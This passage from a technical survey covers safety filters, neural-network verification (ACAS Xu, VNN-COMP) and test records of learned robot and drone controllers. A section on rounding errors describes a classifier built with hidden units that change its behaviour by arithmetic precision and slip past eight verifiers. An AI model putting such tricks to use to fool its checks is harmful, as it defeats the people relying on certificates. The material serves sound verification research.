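on the model, where the designer chooses ε. A disturbance of size δ can reduce dh/dt by at most |b|δ. Since b²/ε − |b|δ is never less than −εδ²/4, h never falls below −εδ²/(4α). A smaller ε gives a tighter guarantee but keeps the machine further from the edge. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, reduced this cost by letting ε grow with h, so that the extra correction is strong near the edge and weak elsewhere.

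The bound can be pessimistic. In the wall example, b is 1, and choosing ε = 1/δ gives exactly the repaired filter. The bound then allows the robot to go 10 centimetres past the wall, although we have already shown that it never crosses.

### A truck with slow brakes

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of such filters on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed a vehicle that braked hard from 16 metres per second. The lead vehicle's motion came from a recording, so it was the same in every run. Here h was the actual gap minus a safe gap that depended on both vehicles' speeds. The team designed the policy behind the filter by hand, but the theorem would apply equally to a learned one.

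The filter used a model in which the truck accelerated exactly as commanded. It kept the safe gap in simulations with this model but consistently failed to on the real truck, because the engine and brakes responded late. The actual and commanded accelerations differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared. The team treated this difference as a disturbance, set δ to 4.5 and added the robust correction, with ε = ε₀e^(λh).

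They tried nine settings, with three runs each. Five kept the safe gap and four did not. The table shows five of the nine.

| ε₀ | λ | Largest shortfall the theorem allows | Lowest measured h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | 202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

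The robust filter worked at suitable settings, but the theorem did not show which settings those were. The truck broke the safe gap at the setting in the last row, which has the strongest proved bound of all nine, and kept the gap at the setting in the second row, where the bound is useless. Even a permitted shortfall of 3.8 metres allows a collision, since the safe gap is only 2 metres when both vehicles have stopped. The evidence that the truck keeps its distance therefore comes from the test runs, which covered one truck and one braking manoeuvre. The value of δ also came from measurements on that truck, and a loaded trailer would require new ones.

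### Wrong positions and late commands

A filter acts on the estimated state. If the estimate places the robot 40 centimetres further from the wall than it is, the filter only keeps the robot from crossing a line 40 centimetres behind the wall.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested a standard and a robust safety filter on a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that balances itself. It drove at 1 metre per second towards a line 2 metres from its origin and estimated its position with a camera. With the standard filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed behind it. The team measured the camera's errors with a motion-capture system and chose 0.4 metres as an upper bound. The robust filter, which allows for every true position within that distance of the estimate, kept the Segway behind the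 line. Its guarantee would no longer hold if poor light or a blank wall caused a larger error.

Timing can also make a safety filter fail. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, simulated a Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. The standard filter succeeded with 40 updates per second but failed with 20, and also failed when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. A robust version succeeded in these tests. It accounts for all the states the robot could reach before the next update, and uses the commands already sent to predict where the robot will be when a new one takes effect.

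### States with no safe command

Unlike the robot near the wall, a car can be too close to stop in time, so distance alone is not a valid barrier function for it. If its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A valid choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = x − v²/10,

where v is the speed towards the wall. This builds the strength of the brakes into the definition of safety. If a wet road halves the braking, a car at the edge of the supposedly safe set, 10 metres away at 10 metres per second, hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

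Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's optimisation may have no solution when safety conflicts with actuator limits. They give tests for whether a solution will always exist for certain linear models.

For more complicated machines, finding a set of states from which recovery is always possible can be the hardest part of the design. Cosner and colleagues' filter treats a state as safe if a *backup controller* could bring the Segway to a known safe region within one second without crossing the line.

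*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead calculates, for every state, how close the machine will come to failure from that state if it does its best to avoid failing. A filter based on this method lets the learned policy act as long as the next state is recoverable, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy. The calculation becomes intractable when the state has many variables.

*Shields* apply the same idea to systems with a finite number of states and actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For example, a rule might require a valve, once opened, to stay open for at least three seconds. The engineer also supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game and finds every state from which the system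 can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The safety proof holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real environment can do.

### Filters that are learned themselves

Engineers can often write down a barrier function for a truck, but not for a robot arm that must rely only on camera images to avoid spilling a bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles such tasks with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict the result of each action. The method approximates the reachability calculation inside this model.

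Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, showed how a safety filter that relies on a learned world model can fail. They trained a world model for a simulated car on data that never showed the car entering a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car entering the region would "teleport" to a safe place, so a filter that relied on the model would have allowed the car to enter.

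Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the earlier kind of learned filter and 20% with the new one. A more cautious variant reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of trials unfinished.

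The new filter's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. If new runs resemble the calibration data, it will rarely mistake familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. The guarantee does not limit how often the filter misses a real danger, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee zero failures.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a neural network to imitate a barrier-function filter. The original filter read the positions of obstacles and people from a simulator. The network received only three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's command. They then used the network to filter commands from three learned navigation policies on a real wheeled robot while people walked in its path.

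| | No filter | Learned filter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials without a collision | 53% | 86% | 92% |
| Real trials without a collision | 39 of 90 | 71 of 90 | not applicable |

The learned filter prevented many collisions, but the robot still collided in 19 of its 90 real trials. Imitation error explains only part of this, since even the teacher collided in about 8% of simulated trials. Yoo and colleagues deliberately limited the teacher to what the camera could have seen, so when a person left the camera's view, it could only extrapolate from their last observed velocity. Adding a safety margin for changes in velocity reduced the teacher's collisions with people from 12.1% to 7.3%. The paper does not present this margin as a probabilistic guarantee.

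Replacing a filter's calculation with a network also means that the algorithm in use is no longer the one the proof covers. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned approximation for computers too slow to run the exact filter, but states that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

### Is a small component enough?

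The main argument for filters is that a small component is easier to check than a large network. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the work of building a shield depends on the safety rule and a very abstract model of the system, so that work can stay manageable even when the learner is complex. The same shield can also protect different learners, including one still in training.

Critics can reply that this only moves the difficulty into the premises. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, lists what a filter needs besides a correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The theorem assumes all of these. The truck's filter was easy to check partly because its model left out the brakes' delay, and that omission caused the violations.

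The truck also illustrates that a failure is much easier to trace to a single premise in a simple filter than in a neural network. The engineers found the false premise by comparing commanded with actual acceleration, and they repaired the filter by adding one term. A simple filter has the greatest advantage when a few measured numbers, such as a gap and two speeds, describe the danger.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a safety filter for *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter used an exact simulator as its model, so it had no model error. It raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe even without model error.

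The filter may also depend on the policy it checks. A robot arm has to touch the object it is picking up, so the filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the object from the policy's *attention*, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image the network is using. This avoids the need for a separate recognition system, but if the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter no longer prevents collisions with that object.

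## Verified neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A safety filter checks a learned network's commands one at a time and leaves the network itself unverified. The alternative is to prove properties of the network. Researchers have often tried this on ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turn instructions to avoid collisions.

ACAS Xu was designed to look up its advice in tables that take up over 2 GB. That is too much for many certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables in less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses the network based on the previous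 advisory and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude.

Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objected that the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so no number of tests can rule out bad advice between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to rule it out by proof.

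### How a verifier checks a network

The networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

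A two-unit network shows how verifiers avoid trying every combination. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier first carries bounds through the layers. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose, because it ignores the fact that the two units can't both be large at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

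- If the first unit is active, x is at least 0. The second unit then outputs zero, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0. The first unit then outputs zero, and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every input. One split was enough for both units because the tighter bound on x also fixed the second unit's state.

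Reluplex works in a similar way on a larger scale. It searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the stated conditions but violates the property. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits on a unit only after several repairs. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. They also proved the general problem NP-complete, so any method will probably fail on some networks.

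### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The table lists this property and six others.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
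| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

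The last counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original tables, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the fourth row came from the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong, and they left the networks unchanged.

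In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) also applied Reluplex to ACAS Xu. They grouped inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters and tried to prove that the network gives that advisory throughout the region around each cluster. They proved this for 125 regions. For another 52, they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. They recommend a run-time monitor that triggers a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the proved regions.

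### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties covers a single output from a single network. An aircraft receives a new advisory every second, and a correct advisory to turn strongly right now does not rule out a harmful advisory to turn left five seconds later. This is a specification mismatch, because proving that individual advisories are correct does not prove that the aircraft will avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues recognised the gap and suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion.

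Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* why aviation's usual methods do not close this gap. Engineers normally break a safety requirement for the whole aircraft into a complete specification for each component, then verify each component against its specification. A neural network's intended behaviour is usually defined only by a set of examples, so engineers have no complete specification to verify the network against. The paper therefore argues for analysing the network and the aircraft together.

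Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the 45 networks. To make conditions as favourable as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all collision states into small cells and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, kept only the states where a network would have given that advisory, and went back another second. A collision is possible if such a chain reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, and impossible if every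 chain ends before then.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before giving it to a network, which made the number of possible inputs finite. A computer can then run the network on every input, whatever the network's size or design. A proof obtained this way covers only the system with rounding. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks, and if it did not recur, they repeated the search with a finer grid.

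The search took less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, a fast intruder approached from behind. The slower aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the error.

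Random tests would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten contained none. In those vertical encounters, simulation found no collision in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

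Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding has no collisions when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result is of little use for most drones. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

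The counterexamples concern an early prototype. They do not show that the original tables or later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe, or that the prototype would increase the total number of collisions. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions across many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

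### Two systems with a closed-loop proof

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) obtained proofs for two of their own systems, which were inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues instructions to turn.

They worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verifier called ReluVal to find every advisory a network could give anywhere in each cell. From these advisories and limits on the aircraft's motion, they calculated every cell the encounter could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The set never included a collision cell. For HorizontalCAS, this took 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 hours of processor time.

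The proof for VerticalCAS assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once, with an acceleration near a stated value. The acceleration could differ from that value by up to 5 feet per second squared before the proof failed. The proof for HorizontalCAS assumes fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the intruder, exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight. Under these conditions the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but even slightly inexact turns broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more conservative networks, which issue more alerts, and these tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2° per second.

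Other realistic conditions caused further problems:

- With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advice until the aircraft collided. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.
- With position errors of up to 5%, Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify HorizontalCAS.
- They could not verify it for two equally fast aircraft either. In general, no such guarantee is possible against an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the protected aircraft, because it can chase that aircraft into a collision.

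Their method assumes that any advisory found in a cell can occur anywhere in that cell, so it includes some encounters that cannot happen. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, but Bak and Tran's replayed collisions show that the prototype is.

The two papers reached opposite conclusions largely because they started from different assumptions. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as Julian and Kochenderfer had, they too proved the 45 ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in about a minute. When they allowed the full range of speeds, they found collisions again.

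### What a robustness certificate covers

For image classifiers, the usual property is *local robustness*. A verifier proves that the network gives the same label to an original image and to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, such as 2/255 of the brightness range. This set of images is called a *norm ball*. The certificate covers any image that an attacker could make by adjusting pixels within the limit.

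Most real-world changes to an image fall outside the ball. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, pixels along the edge of a dark object can change from black to white, a difference of 255/255. Rain, shadow or a new viewing angle can change pixels as much. The certificate applies only to images near the one the verifier started from, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the original label was wrong, every image in the ball gets the same wrong label.

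Enlarging the ball lowers both a network's accuracy and the share of images a verifier can certify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained to be easy to certify on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a limit of 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0%. With a limit of 8/255, a similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could certify 35.5%.

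Researchers have begun to certify networks against more realistic changes to their inputs. One benchmark in the competition covers camera movements, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to check whether the classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers real slanted digits only to the extent that the second network represents slanting accurately.

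### Rounding errors

Even a proof of the right property may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 after each addition, while 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010 because 1,008 rounds up. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so rounding can cause a mismatch between the verified network and its implementation.

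Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate certificates even in networks not designed to deceive the verifier. They trained image classifiers to resist small pixel changes. For each test image, they adjusted the brightness until a verifier could only just certify it, then searched the range of pixel changes the certificate covered for an image that the network, when run, would label differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five common ways of computing the network, 320 cases in all, and found a violation in 82. One fast method of computing the network's layers accounted for 32 of these.

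The 82 cases came from a deliberate search for images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so they do not mean that a quarter of certificates are false. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two labels have almost equal scores. But these certificates failed, because a certificate is supposed to cover every image in the ball, including those an attacker has searched for.

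The danger is much greater if an attacker can design the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a few units to a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The altered network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly on some set-ups and 0.11% on others. In some cases, processing images ten at a time instead of one at a time switched its behaviour.

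Szász and colleagues gave four such networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest network but missed it in two others, including the network that responded to precision. The verifiers' calculations did not cover all the ways a computer might run the network.

This attack matters most to a buyer who accepts an unknown developer's network because it comes with a certificate. A manufacturer that trains its own networks has less reason to expect units hidden in them, but still faces the small errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

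### What sound arithmetic costs

A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors never make a bound too tight. Szász and colleagues prove that simple bound propagation with this rounding also holds for the network as it runs, if the computer always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. A safety proof obtained this way applies only to that set-up, so a new processor or software library may require a new proof. Many fast parallel processors do not add in a fixed order.

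Exact arithmetic would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but Katz and colleagues estimated that it is usually at least ten times slower. They used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex, with checks on the accumulated error, and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The network would also have to use exact arithmetic to match an exact verifier, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

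Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, the computer can remove that error completely. Fewer researchers have studied how to train and verify such networks than ordinary ones. For small controllers, an engineer could instead follow Bak and Tran's approach and install the version that rounds its inputs, so that the aircraft uses the same system as the proof. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to reduce performance slightly.

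### Where the tools stood in 2026

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported eight teams. The July 2026 competition had eleven teams and 3,618 separate checks in its benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second.

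The ACAS Xu properties are still among the benchmarks. Each check is limited to 116 seconds, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days. The table shows the range of network sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the tools must check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions over a whole state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties |
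| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Pixel changes of up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

The size of the largest network overstates how well verification scales, because some of its checks allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are far smaller than those in everyday use, and their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Even networks trained for certification can be difficult to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks on such networks.

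To discourage unsound results, the scoring rules award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Previously, a small numerical tolerance could make "proved" and "violated" both count as correct answers to the same question. Now a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification with no numerical tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version. For most checks nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no competing tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore includes counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

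Some benchmarks already cover feedback loops. The safety certificates in the first row of the table are related to the barrier functions used in safety filters. Each benchmark network combines a certificate with the controller and a model of the plant, so a verifier can check the whole loop at once. However, the plants have only two to six state variables. In another benchmark, the verifier must prove that a neural network controller stabilises a quadrotor drone. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proof also depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

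## Learned robot controllers with test records and no proofs

The learned controllers that fly racing drones and guide walking robots over rubble have strong test records but no proof of stability or safety. Tests have an advantage over proofs because a test of the finished machine needs no model. It runs the real code on the actual motors and sensors, so the results include the effects of any mismatch in the model, algorithm or implementation under the conditions tested. The engineer still has to decide what counts as success and which conditions to test.

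### Training on varied simulations

Reinforcement learning needs so many trials that learning directly on a robot is impractical, as *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore train the policy in simulation and copy it to the robot. A policy trained on a single simulated robot may depend on details that the real robot lacks. *Domain randomisation* reduces this risk by varying the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass, friction and motor strength, between runs. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, credits this technique and better motor models with producing policies that work on real robots without real-world training.

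Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, define the method as choosing the policy K that minimises

E[C(K, θ)],

the average cost when the plant's parameters θ come from a distribution that the designer chooses. Certainty equivalence minimises the cost for a single estimate of θ, and robust control minimises the worst result over a set.

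To see the difference, suppose the strength b of the chemical vessel's heater could be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The policy is u = −kx, and the cost is again the total of x² + u² from an initial error of 1 degree.

| Design rule | Gain k | Cost if b = 0.5 | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume b = 1 | 0.79 | 4.61 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Lowest average cost | 0.89 | 4.17 | 1.98 | 1.83 |
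| Lowest worst-case cost | 1.17 | 3.81 | 2.37 | 3.42 |

Like robust design, domain randomisation prepares the policy for plants that differ from the model. But it has no worst-case theorem, and an average can hide rare failures. That can't happen in this example, where an unstable loop has infinite cost and would make the average infinite too, but robot training uses short runs and finite penalties. If the penalty for a crash is 10 points and a policy crashes one simulated robot in 1,000, its average score falls by only 0.01, and training may still favour that policy if it is slightly faster. Like Venkataraman and Seiler's training on Doyle's plant, the method also covers only the errors that someone thought to vary.

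Theorists have begun to analyse domain randomization for linear plants, though the results below do not cover walking robots or racing drones. Fujinami and colleagues proved that, with a suitable distribution, the method's excess cost eventually falls as fast with more data as any method's does. Robust control did better when data were scarce. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), the same group proved that policy gradient finds the policy with the lowest average cost across a sample of plants if the plants are similar enough. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adds an algorithm that preserves stability and lowers the average cost at every step.

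### Racing against champions

In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their autonomous drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Before the races, they flew the drone around the track, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and continued training in a corrected simulator.

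Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent and four after colliding with a gate. It lost nearly a third of all its races through collisions, which is acceptable in a sport where human pilots crash too. Swift had not learned to recover after a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision system fail.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two optimal control methods. One followed a precomputed fastest trajectory. The other, contouring control, balanced progress along a path against deviation from it. All three used the same simple drone model for design or training. The table shows how often each completed the track.

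| Controller | Simple model | More realistic simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Contouring control | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| Learned policy | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Even the tests on the simple model included a delay and random changes in thrust and drag. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was not simply the better optimiser. A policy trained to follow the same precomputed trajectory tracked it less accurately than optimal control and also failed in the realistic simulator. A policy rewarded for progress through the gates passed them all in that simulator, even without domain randomisation, because it flew closer to the centre of each gate.

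They concluded that the learned policy won because it had a better objective. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors. As with Doyle's controller, the optimisation removed a margin that the objective did not reward. Classical methods can restore that margin by giving up speed. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded on every flight, but its laps took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the learned policy.

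Learned racers have since improved. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), this was the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. A network with three layers of 64 neurons sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it with PPO and varied most of the drone's parameters by 40% or more in many training runs.

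On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. The team's most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributed most of the failures to development or hardware problems. Simulation predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately represent errors in the vision system.

Several crashes had causes outside the randomised parameters. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which ruined the drone's estimate of its position. The network that won the time trial crashed on two of its first four flights for this reason. After the team changed how the estimator handled such readings, the network completed all three remaining flights. Electrical interference also corrupted up to 75% of the camera images on some flights.

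In the next championship final, in January 2026, a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat a different team's drone in a best-of-nine match (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The score was 4–4 when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover (DroneDJ, 2026). Even so, *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on driving at the limits of tyre grip, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at such limits.

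### Robots on legs

Learned controllers also helped the CERBERUS team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots in real underground sites. The team's four-legged robots walked over terrain that would be very hard to describe in a theorem, and they rarely failed in the field.

Published tests are often much smaller. *LoComposition* (2026) tested two versions of a policy on a real four-legged robot. Only one version had learned to save energy. Both completed all five runs on flat ground, but this did not predict their results on a course with steps of 10 and 20 centimetres and a downward ramp. There, the energy-saving version completed four out of five runs and the other completed none. The paper suggests that the other version's gait was more sensitive to timing errors because the robot had all four feet off the ground for about a quarter of the time.

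Cameras are another weak point. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) notes that earlier work on transfer from simulation focused on the robot's motion and contact with the ground, while differences between simulated and real images remained a problem. The racing team's simulator had a similar problem.

### What a deliberate search finds

Random tests seldom produce the sequence of small disturbances that defeats a policy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network, an *adversary*, to look for such sequences. They began with a simple walking policy. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary, using pushes no stronger than those in the tests, made the robot fall every time. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics had five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, only three succeeded.

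The team then attacked a policy from the winning entry in the underground competition. The adversary could alter the robot's tilt readings by up to 3° and choose its walking commands, up to half a metre per second. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. It stayed up when the tilt errors were at most 2°. Ordinary tilt errors reached almost 3° when the robot walked across an indoor floor, so errors of this size were realistic, although they would seldom occur in the most harmful order by chance.

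Within the chosen limits, this robot stayed upright under tilt errors, commands or pushes on the feet alone, but any two of them together toppled it.

Shi and colleagues improved the policy by including the adversary in 5% of further simulated training. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and the policy followed commands about as accurately as before. Domain randomisation alone had helped less. A policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but it still fell.

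Results from the board game Go are less encouraging. Go has no gap between simulation and reality, since the simulated game has the same rules as the real one. Yet the adversaries in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. They lost to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by leading it into positions that it misjudged, usually involving a ring-shaped group of stones.

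Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | Games won by earlier adversaries | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

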